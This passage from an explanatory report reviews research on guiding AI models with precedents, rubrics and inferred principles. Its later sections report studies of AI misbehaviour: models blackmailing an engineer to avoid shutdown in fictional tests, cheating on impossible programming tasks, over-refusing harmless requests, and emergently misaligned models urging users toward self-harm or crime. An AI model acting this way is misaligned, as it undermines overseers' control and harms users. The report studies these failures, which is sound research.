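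This gives an upper limit on coverage, in the sense of rulings that can predict the answer. But the limit can be very loose. Suppose the retrieved decisions had nothing to do with the new case, and each possible decision was equally common. The oracle would still be right this often:

| Window size | Keep or remove | Rating from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 49% |
| 5 | 97% | 67% |
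| 10 | 99.9% | 89% |
| 15 | Over 99.9% | 96% |

With 15 cases and two possible decisions, a perfect oracle score is almost no evidence that the precedents were relevant. The score would be more informative for an AI model's replies, which can differ in many ways, but someone would first have to define when two replies count as the same decision.

Chen and Zhang's other reference line is stricter. It takes the majority decision of the whole window, without a judge selecting anything. When this majority is correct, the past decisions are enough to predict the answer. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the benefit of examples this kind of vote can explain. Models sorted political texts into categories, with the most similar labeled texts as examples. On the two tasks where the examples helped substantially, copying their majority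 label recovered 74–93% of the improvement, without a language model reading the text. Random examples made the models worse. So most of the benefit came from having similar cases with the right answer, which a collection can offer only for situations it already covers well.

### Unfamiliar cases

Chen and Zhang shuffled the cases for each group, then used 10% as precedents and another 10% for testing. A test comment from r/Games therefore had precedents from r/Games, many of which probably dealt with the same recurring problems, such as advertising and insults. The gains of 16 to 33 points show that past decisions can help decide similar cases. Because the researchers never tested on a kind of case that they had excluded from the precedents, the results don't show whether decisions about spam can help with a medical rumor.

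The decisions were also simpler than those an AI model faces. A vote can settle whether to keep or remove a comment, but it can't produce the reply to someone who wants a promise of a 50% saving without caveats. The precedents were past moderation decisions and averages of individual ratings, made without deliberation. A minipublic's rulings might be more consistent, or they might depend on reasons that a vote leaves out.

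Yao and colleagues came closer to testing how far a precedent's influence extends. In one run, they replaced the near-copies of each request with near-copies of a different request under the same policy. Changing the recorded decisions from denial to approval then raised DeepSeek's approval rate by only 9 points, with a margin of error that reached zero, compared with 42.7 points for the original near-copies. The replacement cases still came from the same company and rules, so they were not really a new kind of situation. The effect of the cases' facts remained at 22.3 points. A ruling on a less similar case may therefore affect a model mainly through the case's facts, in a direction the panel did not intend.

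A test on familiar material can greatly overstate how well a system finds precedents. Sha, Sivanesan and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Prior Case Retrieval*, built systems to find the earlier judgments that an Indian court had cited. Their score averages one divided by the rank of the first relevant case, so it is 1 if that case always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. Rankers that scored up to 0.97 on the researchers' internal tests scored as low as 0.14 on the official one. The researchers then made sure no query appeared in both their training and validation data, and their final system reached 0.61.

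A bigger collection helps. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CaseLaw*, tested a binding vote of precedents at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company. They used posts about one sensitive topic, hostility between men and women, and sorted them into four levels of risk. With a window of up to 16 cases, the average F1 score across the four levels grew with the number of stored cases:

| Stored cases | Average F1 | 100-person sittings at 80 rulings each |
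|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 64.0% | 12.5 |
| 5,000 | 72.3% | 62.5 |
| 20,000 | 78.4% | 250 |
| 40,000 | 83.8% | 500 |

Each doubling of the collection added about 3.7 points on average. The last column shows what it would take for panels to make these rulings at the fastest pace considered earlier, with each panel split into groups of ten. A company can get 40,000 decisions from its paid moderators, but 500 panels would be far too many for one topic on one platform.

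The stored cases also need to differ from one another. When three quarters of the 40,000 cases belonged to groups of near-duplicates, the score fell to 69.5%, below the result for 5,000 distinct cases. Near-duplicates can fill the window and outweigh a more relevant case. A repository that varies one fact at a time could have this problem, since a seed and its 15 variants would fill a 16-case window. Having too many cases with the same decision lowers the score similarly. When the most common risk level had eight times as many cases as the least common, the score was 69.3%.

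### Mistaken and outdated rulings

People can change stored precedents without retraining the model. Lu and colleagues simulated a new policy that exempted, for example, posts about a specific person that don't generalize to all men or women. This changed the correct answer for 20% of the posts. After they updated the stored decisions, the system's average precision (the share of its labels that were correct) fell only from 84.6% to 82.9%, while that of a model trained to sort the posts fell from 77.2% to 65.1%. A panel could similarly overrule some of its past decisions, but only if someone finds all the affected cases.

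The same openness lets errors spread. Yao and colleagues reversed a random quarter of the decisions in a store of past cases, and DeepSeek's new decisions moved about 18 points toward the errors. When they reversed decisions in the cases that the search ranked highest, the shift was 40 points. Small panels whose verdicts depend on chance would add similar errors to a repository.

Yao and colleagues had a model decide each retrieved case itself and show its own answer instead of the stored one. This seemed to remove most of the shift. But if the stored decision is a panel's ruling, doing so replaces the panel's judgment with the model's, and the model can't distinguish a mistake from a view that differs from its own.

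### Cases that only look alike

Retrieval assumes that texts with similar embeddings deserve similar decisions. Majumdar and colleagues collected 1,000 posts that Bluesky had not flagged but that were the most similar to posts it had. Human reviewers judged 34.6% of them to be violations, compared with 2.7% of random posts. So similarity was a useful warning sign, but copying the decision from the flagged lookalike would have been wrong about two times in three. (The true share is probably lower for all lookalikes, because this sample left out the ones that Bluesky had already caught.)

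Similar examples also misled the models in that study. Most models did best with past decisions when they were given typical examples of each violation. When they were given the examples most similar to the new post, performance dropped sharply because they flagged too many harmless posts, often as rude. This may be because the researchers selected flagged posts by their similarity to the new post but added ten safe posts chosen without regard to it. A harmless joke could then appear next to ten similar jokes that Bluesky had flagged and no similar joke that it had allowed. A panel that ruled mainly on dangerous requests would create the same imbalance.

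A small change in wording can reverse a moral judgment. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes a test with pairs of near-identical scenarios, such as cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" or "to shave him". In another pair, a person always pays off debts before buying things for themselves, or before buying food for their children. People's average rating fell from 2.56 for the first version to −0.32 for the second, while a language model's rose from 3.7 to 3.81. The test measured moral ratings, not retrieval, but a similarity search would probably treat the scenarios in such a pair as close precedents for each other.

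Legal searches have related problems. Sha and colleagues found that two judgments may cite the same statute without being relevant to each other. On a Chinese benchmark, *When Rules Learn* (2026) reports that keyword search found more of the relevant cases, on average, than embeddings did, including embeddings trained on legal texts. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025) proves that for embeddings of any fixed length, some collections contain combinations of documents that no query can return together as the top results. A request about a locked door and a sick teenager might need one ruling about entry and another about emergencies, and it's possible that no query would retrieve both.

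Better descriptions of the cases can reduce these errors. Lu and colleagues trained a model on 100,000 annotated posts to extract each post's main claim, topic, type of expression and most revealing phrases, and then embedded this description. On a set with equal numbers of safe and unsafe posts, precision was 66–67% with embeddings of the raw text and 86–88% with embeddings of the descriptions. The extracted fields partly serve as factors, and someone again has to decide what to include in them.

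Their system also gives every stored case its own minimum similarity. A case's vote counts only if the new post is at least that similar to it, and if no case qualifies, the post goes to a human reviewer. This corrects the default in Chen and Zhang's method, which copies the nearest case however distant it is. The minimum works for a request that resembles nothing in the collection, but it wouldn't prevent the ruling on shaving an elder from being applied to shaming one, because those two texts differ by a single letter and their similarity would pass almost any threshold.

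## Drawing general rules and values out of judged examples

Someone who knew a panel's reason for a ruling could apply it to cases worded quite differently, and could see when it didn't fit a case that only looked similar, such as one about shaming an elder instead of shaving one. Several projects have tried to infer such reasons, in the form of rules or values, from people's judgments on concrete examples, whereas Collective Constitutional AI started with principles. In all of these projects, people judged individually, without deliberating together.

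### From rankings to a rule change

In August 2025, OpenAI published *Collective alignment*, a study that turned individual judgments into new wording for its Model Spec. The company recruited about 1,000 people who could read English, in 19 countries, with roughly a third in the United States. Each person reviewed five to 20 prompts on subjects where people disagree about the best answer. For each prompt, they ranked four AI responses, most of them written to represent different opinions, and explained their choices.

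The participants didn't read the Model Spec. To compare their views with it, the researchers gave the document to a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, and had it rank the same responses. The rankings from this "Model Spec Ranker" matched the participants' about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and the disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

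The 80% reflects the ranker's training as well as the Spec. The ranker had already learned about human preferences, so it would probably agree with people fairly often without any document. In a study described below, GPT-4o matched people's choices about 73% of the time with no written principles.

The researchers then looked for rule changes that would reduce the largest disagreements. In an automated loop, a reasoning model read the rankings and explanations and proposed new wording. The ranker ranked the responses again under that wording, and the researchers kept proposals that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. They gave the reasoning model either large batches of conversations, to find broad patterns, or single conversations, to find subtle ones. Both methods produced much the same proposals.

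In a separate loop, a researcher read the material and wrote the proposals. A model then judged whether the participants' explanations supported each proposal, contradicted it or didn't address it. The researcher noticed things the automated loop missed. For example, they inferred from one conversation that people would want a model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. But a researcher can't read everything when there are many participants.

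Both loops require a guess about what a judgment on one conversation means for other conversations. Suppose a participant ranks four responses and puts one with a persuasive speech for a candidate first. The participant may think that models should write political speeches for anyone, or that they should do whatever the user asks, or only that this speech was better than the other three responses. A written explanation helps, but it still concerns a single speech. OpenAI concedes that deciding whether such comments support a general change "is not an exact science". To find out for certain, it would have had to ask people about the proposed rule and its effects on the model's behavior, but it never had the participants check the final proposals.

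### What OpenAI adopted

The researchers distinguished clarifications from changes of principle. A clarification was a case where people wanted something that already fit the Spec's principles, but the wording left room for doubt. The proposals then went through internal review. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), two summaries of the study, describe the same three outcomes:

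| Proposal | Outcome | OpenAI's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Make clear that political content for a broad audience is acceptable whatever the topic | Adopted | The old wording was ambiguous |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular people | Not adopted | Risk of individual political targeting on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | OpenAI already intended this, but it needed more research and safeguards |

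OpenAI adopted a modest change. The earlier Spec allowed "general persuasive political content" unless it exploited the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) keeps that exception and adds that the permission applies regardless of topic, politician or party. It still restricts tailored political persuasion and most erotica.

Many participants favored the proposal on tailored content, but OpenAI had a serious reason for rejecting it. Participants had judged one conversation at a time. A single letter written to persuade one voter does little harm, but a model that writes such letters for anybody can write millions. A rule has effects that none of its individual cases has, and people who see only the cases have no reason to think about those effects. Participants might have accepted OpenAI's reason if they had heard it, or they might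 have wanted tailored content anyway. OpenAI acknowledges that participants didn't weigh principles against each other, and that better methods would give them more context and more time to deliberate.

OpenAI's staff make the final decision on any change to the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose a change, and a broad group from different departments approves updates. Public input is one source of ideas, alongside internal testing, new products and safety policy.

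### Criteria for a single prompt

The same participants also gave their reasons in a more usable form. After ranking the responses to a prompt, each person rated six criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could add their own. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) turned these ratings into one rubric for each prompt, which is a list of criteria for scoring a response. Removing unclear or irrelevant entries left 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria. About 17 people contributed to each rubric.

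One prompt asks whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. Participants wanted the model to cite real pilot programs, present both sides, and avoid hinting that poorer people are lazy.

To score a response, the researchers add up the contributions of all the criteria it meets and divide by the highest achievable total. Each criterion contributes *r* × *n*^(1/4), where *r* is its average rating and *n* is the number of people who rated it. With invented ratings, the basic income rubric might include:

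| Criterion | Average rating | Raters | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cites evidence from pilot programs | 6 | 16 | 12 |
| Hints that poorer people are lazy | −7 | 16 | −14 |
| Explains where the idea came from | 9 | 1 | 9 |

The best possible response meets the first and last criteria and scores 21 points. A response that only cites the evidence scores 12/21, or 0.57. If it also hints that poorer people are lazy, its score falls to −2/21, or about −0.10.

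The fourth root gives 16 raters only twice the weight of one. A criterion written by a participant has only one rater, because nobody else saw it. Someone who writes a criterion and rates it 10 therefore has as much influence on the score as 16 people who give another criterion an average of 5. This keeps unusual views in the rubric, but it makes the score less representative of the group.

The researchers also made a shorter version, CoVal-core, with up to four highly rated criteria per prompt that are meant to be compatible. A response's score is the share of these criteria it meets. The shorter rubrics still leave much to interpretation. In one prompt, a parent wants help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". The core rubric requires the model to avoid personal opinions, but also to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. It is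 hard to see how a response could fully do both. The chat version of GPT-5 got credit for both, although its answer left a blank for the family's own belief and took no position on moral legitimacy.

### New responses to old prompts

Hitzig and colleagues tested the scores in a follow-up study with 982 people and 140 of the prompts. 685 had taken part before and judged prompts they already knew, while 297 were new. All participants ranked three responses to each prompt: the favorite from the original study, a version rewritten to meet more of the criteria, and a version rewritten the same number of times just to be clearer and more helpful.

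In individual comparisons, people preferred the higher-scoring response a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the combined ranking of all the raters more often, with the full rubrics ordering 75% of the pairs the same way and the core rubrics 76%.

Disagreement among the raters can explain the difference. If 70% of people prefer one response to another, a score that always identifies the group's favorite will still match only 70% of individual choices. A score that identifies the favorite three quarters of the time will match 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3, or 60%. We would therefore expect both results if people typically split about 70 to 30. With that split, better criteria could raise the 60% to at most about 70%, because people would still disagree.

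The follow-up may have been a relatively easy test, because one of the three responses had been rewritten to meet the criteria. In the original study, where the four responses mostly represented different opinions, the full rubrics ordered only 61% of the pairs as the group did, and the core rubrics 58%, compared with 50% for guessing. Even these figures should have been biased upward, since the people who ranked the responses had also rated the criteria. Hitzig and colleagues caution that the two sets of responses differ too much for a straightforward comparison. But a panel's disputes are usually between different opinions, so the lower figures may be the better guide.

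All of these tests used prompts that already had a rubric. They show that the criteria extend to new responses and new raters. This is useful because a ranking only orders four particular responses, while a rubric can score any response to the same prompt, though not responses to other prompts. For example, the criterion about basic income pilots doesn't apply to a question about the minimum wage unless someone rewrites it, perhaps as "cite evidence from places that have tried the policy". Nobody rated that broader criterion, and people might not want it for every question about policy.

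Under the earlier assumptions, the thousand most common types of situation would account for about half of all use. There are about a thousand prompts, but the researchers chose them because they were contested, not common, so the rubrics probably apply directly to much less than half of all use.

### Values tied to contexts

A value can apply to more cases than a criterion written for one prompt, but a word like "honesty" is too vague to guide a model. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried to find something in between. They recruited a representative sample of 500 Americans and used three deliberately divisive prompts, including a request for advice about abortion.

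A chatbot interviews each participant about what they pay attention to when they make a choice of this kind, and keeps only the considerations that matter to the person for their own sake. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may check whether it is open and whether it is quiet enough to talk intimately, but only the second consideration expresses a value. The chatbot puts the results on a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to.

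This separates values that share a name. One card about honesty describes matching statements to the strength of the evidence, another describes choosing words the listener won't misunderstand, and a third describes speaking in line with one's authentic self. A model that followed the first card would add caveats to the paragraph about a 50% saving, while one that followed the third would get little guidance from it.

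Participants then see two cards and a context, and decide which value is wiser there. The paper defines one value as wiser than another in a context if a person who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the other. The wiser value may express more clearly what was important about the other, or balance it with something else that matters. Each result becomes a record of the form (context, value 1, value 2), where value 2 is the wiser. These records make up the "moral graph".

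In the trial, 89.1% of participants felt the process represented them well, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value wasn't voted the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often rose to the top of the graph even though no one had named these people as experts.

To apply the graph to a new request, a model has to recognize the context and find the wisest values for it. This works only if the new context is close enough to one that people judged. One value from the trial is to encourage people to make their own choice without imposing any other agenda. That value seems to carry over well from a religious woman considering an abortion to a monk considering leaving his order, but applying it could be fatal for a diabetic who wants to stop taking insulin for religious reasons. All three requests involve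 faith and a personal decision, so someone has to notice that the third belongs in a different context.

Klingefjord and colleagues make this ability to carry over to new situations one of their six requirements for a good target, though they accept that it will sometimes be impossible. They call their results promising on all six, but the significant advance they claim is in robustness, legitimacy, detail and the ability to grow with more participants, not in transfer to new situations. They also used only three prompts, which is a narrow base for showing that a value transfers, and left training a model on the graph to later work. The moral graph is a plausible way to record which values people consider wise in a context they have discussed, but the evidence is much weaker for contexts they haven't discussed.

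### Principles from choices alone

Many datasets contain only choices between two responses, with no explanations or interviews. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) tries to recover principles from these choices, reversing Constitutional AI, which starts from principles. The method looks for a constitution of at most *n* principles that leads a language model to make as many of the original choices as possible.

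1. A model sees a pair of responses, learns which one the annotator preferred, and suggests principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
2. An embedding model sorts the suggestions into groups with similar meanings.
3. The method keeps one randomly chosen principle from each group.
4. A model applies every remaining principle to every pair and votes for the first response, the second, or neither if the principle isn't relevant.
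5. The method discards principles that did more harm than good, ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones, and keeps the top of the list.

By default, the last step also discards any principle that is relevant to fewer than 10% of the pairs. This removes principles that fit one or two choices by accident, but it would also remove a principle about hints of suicide if such hints appeared in one conversation in a hundred.

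In a first test, the researchers made up 30 choices based on three arbitrary rules, such as preferring cats to dogs and lemon ice cream to raspberry. The method often recovered principles close to those rules. They then used AlpacaEval, a dataset of 648 pairs of responses that four people had each judged. The method derived a constitution from 65 pairs, and a model used it to judge 65 new pairs from the same dataset.

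GPT-4o agreed with people about as often with the constitution as without one. It had little room to improve, because its training had already taught it similar preferences. The researchers therefore reversed all the human choices, so that the rejected response counted as the better one, and derived new constitutions. With these, GPT-4o agreed with 66% of the reversed choices, compared with 27% without a constitution. In a larger version, with 324 pairs for deriving the principles and 324 for testing, the figures were 61% and 34%. In the smaller test, GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same constitutions.

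These are large gains, but the much simpler rule of always picking the response GPT-4o liked less would have done better. If GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed choices by picking the response it liked, this rule would have agreed with about 73%. So the constitutions conveyed that these annotators had unusual tastes, but the test doesn't show that they captured anything more specific. The experiment with cats and ice cream is better evidence that the method can find specific rules, at least when the choices follow three simple ones.

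### One list of principles, several decisions

A list of inferred principles leaves open how to combine them. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods, using six language models and three datasets of human choices on which guessing would be right half the time. In one method, an AI model reads the whole list and makes its own judgment. The others are fixed procedures, including a majority vote, in which each relevant principle gets one vote, and a priority vote, which uses only the relevant principle with the best record.

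| How the list produces a decision | Choices used to derive the list | New choices | New choices, improved list |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model decides | 66.4% | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote | 69.5% | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Priority vote | 65.2% | 60.1% | 62.5% |

The majority vote was almost nine points less accurate on new choices than on the original ones. The researchers had selected up to 30 principles because their majority vote reproduced the original choices well, and part of that fit was luck. Any rule inferred from rulings has this problem, so its agreement with those rulings overstates how well it will predict new ones.

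For the improved list, a model tested candidate principles on a small sample, dropped weak ones, and rewrote doubtful ones after seeing examples where they had succeeded and failed. The majority vote then did almost as well as the AI model, but the two still differed on many of the new choices, agreeing 73.4% of the time with the original list and 78.4% with the improved one. A developer who adopts the improved list therefore still has to decide what to do in about one case in five.

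The models also disagreed about how to apply individual principles. When two models both considered a principle relevant to a pair, they favored the same response only 72–73% of the time. When a single model judged the same pairs twice, its judgments matched 80.5% of the time, so part of the disagreement is noise and the rest reflects different readings. Inferred principles, like those people vote on directly, can therefore be read in different ways.

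It may also be impossible to replace the AI model with a short rulebook. A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer determines the next question. Clifford and colleagues prove that a tree needs at least 2^((*d*−1)/2) endpoints to reproduce a majority vote of *d* principles exactly, which is 16,384 for 29 principles. A strict order of priority among the same 29 needs only 59 endpoints. A short set of if-then rules therefore can't exactly reproduce the decisions of a panel that weighs many considerations at once, and it will tend to let a few considerations override the rest.

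### Two rules for the same judgments

Findeis and colleagues describe their constitutions as a "lossy", non-unique compression of the data, and Clifford and colleagues found that lists with substantially different content can reproduce people's choices equally well. Different rules could fit the same choices even if people were perfectly consistent. In the locked-door example, six factors gave 64 situations. There are 2⁶⁴ possible rules for whether to answer or refuse in each situation, and ten rulings leave 2⁵⁴ of them, or about 18 quadrillion.

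Almost all of those rules are absurd, and the number drops quickly if one assumes that the right rule is simple. Suppose 20 features might matter, and the panel's real rule is to refuse whenever a certain set of them is present. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, such rules, but the panel can identify the right one by ruling on 20 cases, each of which leaves out a different feature and includes the other 19. If the panel still refuses, the missing feature wasn't part of the rule. A single panel could make 20 rulings, whereas judging every situation would take about a million. This reduction depends entirely on the assumption about the rule's form, which the rulings can't confirm.

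Two simple, sensible rules can also fit the same rulings. Suppose a panel has judged three requests similar to examples in the October 2025 Model Spec. One rule would forbid political persuasion tailored to particular people or groups, while another would forbid political persuasion that exploits people's fears or insecurities.

| Request | Panel's ruling | No tailoring | No exploiting fears |
|---|---|---|---|
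| A speech for the general public about why a candidate is the best choice | Write | Write | Write |
| A letter that plays on a neighbor's insecurities to turn him against the mayor | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Posts that use young Britons' money worries to stir up anti-government feeling | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| A letter telling parents of small children how a candidate's childcare plan would help them | None | Refuse | Write |
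| A national advertisement that plays on fear of crime | None | Write | Refuse |

Both rules match all three rulings, so checking for agreement can't distinguish them. A hundred more rulings wouldn't help if every request did both things or neither. A ruling on the childcare letter would be enough to eliminate one of the rules.

OpenAI uses relatively few examples in the Spec and usually puts them near a decision boundary, where they can distinguish between rules like these. For example, OpenAI lists as forbidden a request for a letter to persuade 32-year-old Black men to support abortion bans. The request names a group but doesn't mention any fear or insecurity, so the rule against tailoring is the one that fits the Spec.

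That rule is also ambiguous. In another of the Spec's examples, a 41-year-old father of two is thinking of voting for Candidate X and asks the model to change his mind. The persuasion would be tailored to him, but he has asked for it. A panel that objected to tailoring because it works on people without their knowledge would probably let the model help. OpenAI instead has the model offer relevant information and general arguments for the other candidate, because otherwise anyone could get a tailored message by pretending to be the person they want to manipulate. That reason depends on how people would abuse the rule, and nobody could have inferred it from the three rulings.

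## Training a model on rulings

A developer can train a model on the three rulings and many others like them instead of choosing between the rule against tailoring and the rule against exploiting fears. The model then applies whatever pattern it learned to new requests. Since several rules can fit the same rulings, that pattern may be one of these two rules, a mixture of them, or something nobody would have thought to write down.

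A model trained on rulings doesn't have to search a repository for every message. It can write a whole reply instead of copying a verdict, and it has some answer even for a request that resembles no stored case. But no one can cite a precedent for its answer, as they could if the model had looked one up. If the model refuses to help the parent outside the locked bathroom, the cause might be the ruling on the user who had been told to keep out, thousands of unrelated refusals, or crime stories in the text it first learned from. Overruling a decision also requires retraining the model.

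### From a ruling to a change in the model

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer shows the model a request and the reply it should give. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and training adjusts its parameters to make the words of that reply more likely. The error for each word is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave it, so raising *p* from 0.1 to 0.9 cuts the error from 2.3 to 0.1. The error is calculated only on the words of the reply, so if the reply leaves out the panel's reason for helping the tenant, training doesn't specify that reason. The panel ruled only that the model should answer, so somebody still has to write the instructions for opening the lock.

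In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies and a grader scores them. Training then makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader can be a person or an AI model that applies a ruling or a rubric. The score is usually a single number, which contains much less information than a full reply.

OpenAI introduced a third method, deliberative alignment, in 2024 for its o-series of reasoning models. It trains a model to reason over written safety rules before it replies. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the first stage with openly available models. A model receives a harmful request along with the rules for that type of harm, and writes out its reasoning and a reply. A second model discards the poor results. The developer then trains the model on the request, reasoning and reply without the rules, so it learns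 to reason from rules it can no longer see. The model can name the rule it applies in its reasoning, which restores some of what training loses. But training shaped the reasoning as well as the reply, so the reasoning doesn't prove what decided the answer.

### Long rules against short rules with cases

Jin and colleagues suspected that long lists of rules make models rigid. Their example is an instructor who hosts a simple website for students to attack as part of a course. A model with a rule against helping with cyberattacks would probably refuse, though the assignment is harmless.

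They wrote detailed rules covering twelve categories of harm, and compared them with a short instruction (such as to "reflect well on social norms and applicable law") plus illustrative cases. At first they only put these texts in the prompt, without training. This table shows how much useful information the models gave in response to harmful requests, so lower scores are better:

| Model | No instructions | Long rules | Short rules with cases |
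|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.64 | 2.28 | 0.00 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 1.20 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Deepthought-8B | 7.02 | 1.20 | 0.24 |

The cases worked best with all three models, while the long rules made LLaMA-3-8B slightly worse. The LLaMA models had little room to improve, though. Of the test's 313 requests, LLaMA-3-8B complied with about two without instructions, eight with the long rules and one with the cases. The long rules also made all three models less helpful with harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to "eliminate jobs at my company". Jin and colleagues think the rules may lead a model to fixate on words like "eliminate".

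In this comparison, the prompt with cases also had much shorter rules. The researchers tested neither the short rules alone nor the long rules with cases added, so the improvement may come from the cases, the shorter rules or both. The researchers selected some of the cases and had models generate others, and none came from a panel.

They then trained models on 500 harmful requests, with different replies in each version. Training LLaMA-3-8B on bare refusals lowered its harmful score to 0.00, but it also refused many harmless requests. Training on replies that reasoned from the long rules gave a score of 0.87, slightly worse than no training, and training on replies that reasoned from cases gave 0.32. The model trained on cases answered 85.2% of the harmless requests, compared with 88.0% before training.

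Reinforcement learning removed that loss. In the full method, which Jin and colleagues call case-augmented deliberative alignment, a reply scores −1 if it complies with a harmful request, 0 if it refuses without reasoning and 1 if it refuses with reasoning. A penalty keeps the model close to its earlier behavior. Trained this way, LLaMA-3-8B answered 89.1% of the harmless requests and complied with 0.2% of the harmful ones. It also resisted attempts to trick it more often than the other versions did, though by no means always.

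This result is encouraging because it took only 500 examples, which a panel split into small groups could judge in about six sittings. But the correct ruling was the same in all 500. A panel would rule "answer" in some cases and "refuse" in others that look much alike, and the model would have to learn where the boundary lies. The reward also didn't depend on the quality of the reasoning, because the researchers had found that the reasoning was generally good once the model refused. A panel that cared about the reasons behind a refusal would need a stricter grader.

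### Do reasons carry further than examples?

Anthropic has tested more directly whether reasons help a model extend what it learned. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses a failure of the Claude 4 models. In fictional tests, a model acting as an agent could advance its goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer who planned to shut it down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests.

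The researchers trained the model on about 10,000 similar generated scenarios in which it did the right thing, but the rate fell only to 15%. They then regenerated the responses with an extra instruction, for example to think carefully about the role of AI agents and be open about uncertainty, and deleted the instruction before training. The model acted acceptably in both sets, but in the second it explained its ethical reasons more fully. Training on that set reduced the rate to about 3%.

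In an even more efficient dataset, users ask for advice about their own ethical dilemmas, and the model gives a thoughtful answer in line with Anthropic's constitution. This dataset contained no tests like the earlier ones.

| What the model learned from | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehavior in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, right actions | 30 million | 15% |
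| Similar scenarios, right actions with reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same kind of scenarios, larger set | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users about their dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on 28 times as many tokens (words or parts of words) about situations like the test. On a broader assessment of misaligned behavior, the model trained on advice did better than both models trained on scenarios similar to the test.

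It's hard to separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of the general quality of the writing. In the last step of producing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without this step, the rate was 19%, even though the users' dilemmas were the same and the answers still gave advice. So just including some explanation isn't enough.

Someone has to supply the reasons for a panel's rulings. If the panel doesn't and a developer has an AI model write them, the trained model may extend the rulings to new cases using the AI's reasoning rather than the panel's.

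Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents that explain the constitution and on stories about AI characters who behave well. Neither was specifically about blackmail, but together they cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefits of training on documents about the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning. A panel's principles and reasons could be written up as documents of this kind.

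OpenAI got a much weaker result from a similar idea. Its paper *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes training a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose the right action, including why they avoided the alternative. A second model was trained on documents about AIs that misbehave, and a third on neither set. The first model did best on multiple-choice questions close to the documents. In more realistic conversations, the first two models mostly scored about the same, and in tests where the models acted as agents, the averages of all three were not significantly different. On one test of concern for human well-being, the second model did better than the first.

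The two companies' experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the cause. OpenAI used fictional scenarios from an earlier study, not explanations of its own specification, and gave the model no safety training afterwards. But its documents contained reasons, so including reasons in the training text doesn't guarantee that good behavior extends to new situations.

OpenAI had more success with rewards. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with realistic conversations and criteria for traits such as truthfulness and caution. In one conversation, a user writing about turmeric for Crohn's disease can't find a study that the model cited earlier, and the criteria reward the model for retracting the claim. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 independent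 tests than a model given the same amount of ordinary training, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for running many tests, 30 of the gains and three of the losses were statistically significant.

Another version used only conversations about health, and it improved on 17 of 19 tests outside health. On one set of impossible programming tasks, which a model can pass only by cheating, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. When the researchers kept the conversations from all the subjects but rewarded general helpfulness, scores didn't improve significantly on any of the ten main tests, so the gains depended on the criteria and not only on the choice of situations. The rubrics from OpenAI's study of public input could serve as such criteria, although here the researchers took the traits from the literature on AI safety and didn't ask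 the public.

### When narrow training spreads too far

The same tendency can do harm. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model told users to electrocute themselves and recommended violence as a way to make money quickly.

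In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same effect from training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on wrong car advice, GPT-4o suggested that someone who needed money rob a bank. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also had this effect, even though a reward contains much less information about how to behave than a written reply does.

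Wang and colleagues explain it by the characters, or personas, that a model learns from ordinary text. A malicious or sarcastic character is likely to give bad car advice, so training on such advice can strengthen that character, which then appears in answers about money too. They found a pattern of internal activity they call a "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misbehave, and subtracting it from the retrained models suppressed much of their misbehavior. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced similar patterns in four open models to web texts about villains and domination.

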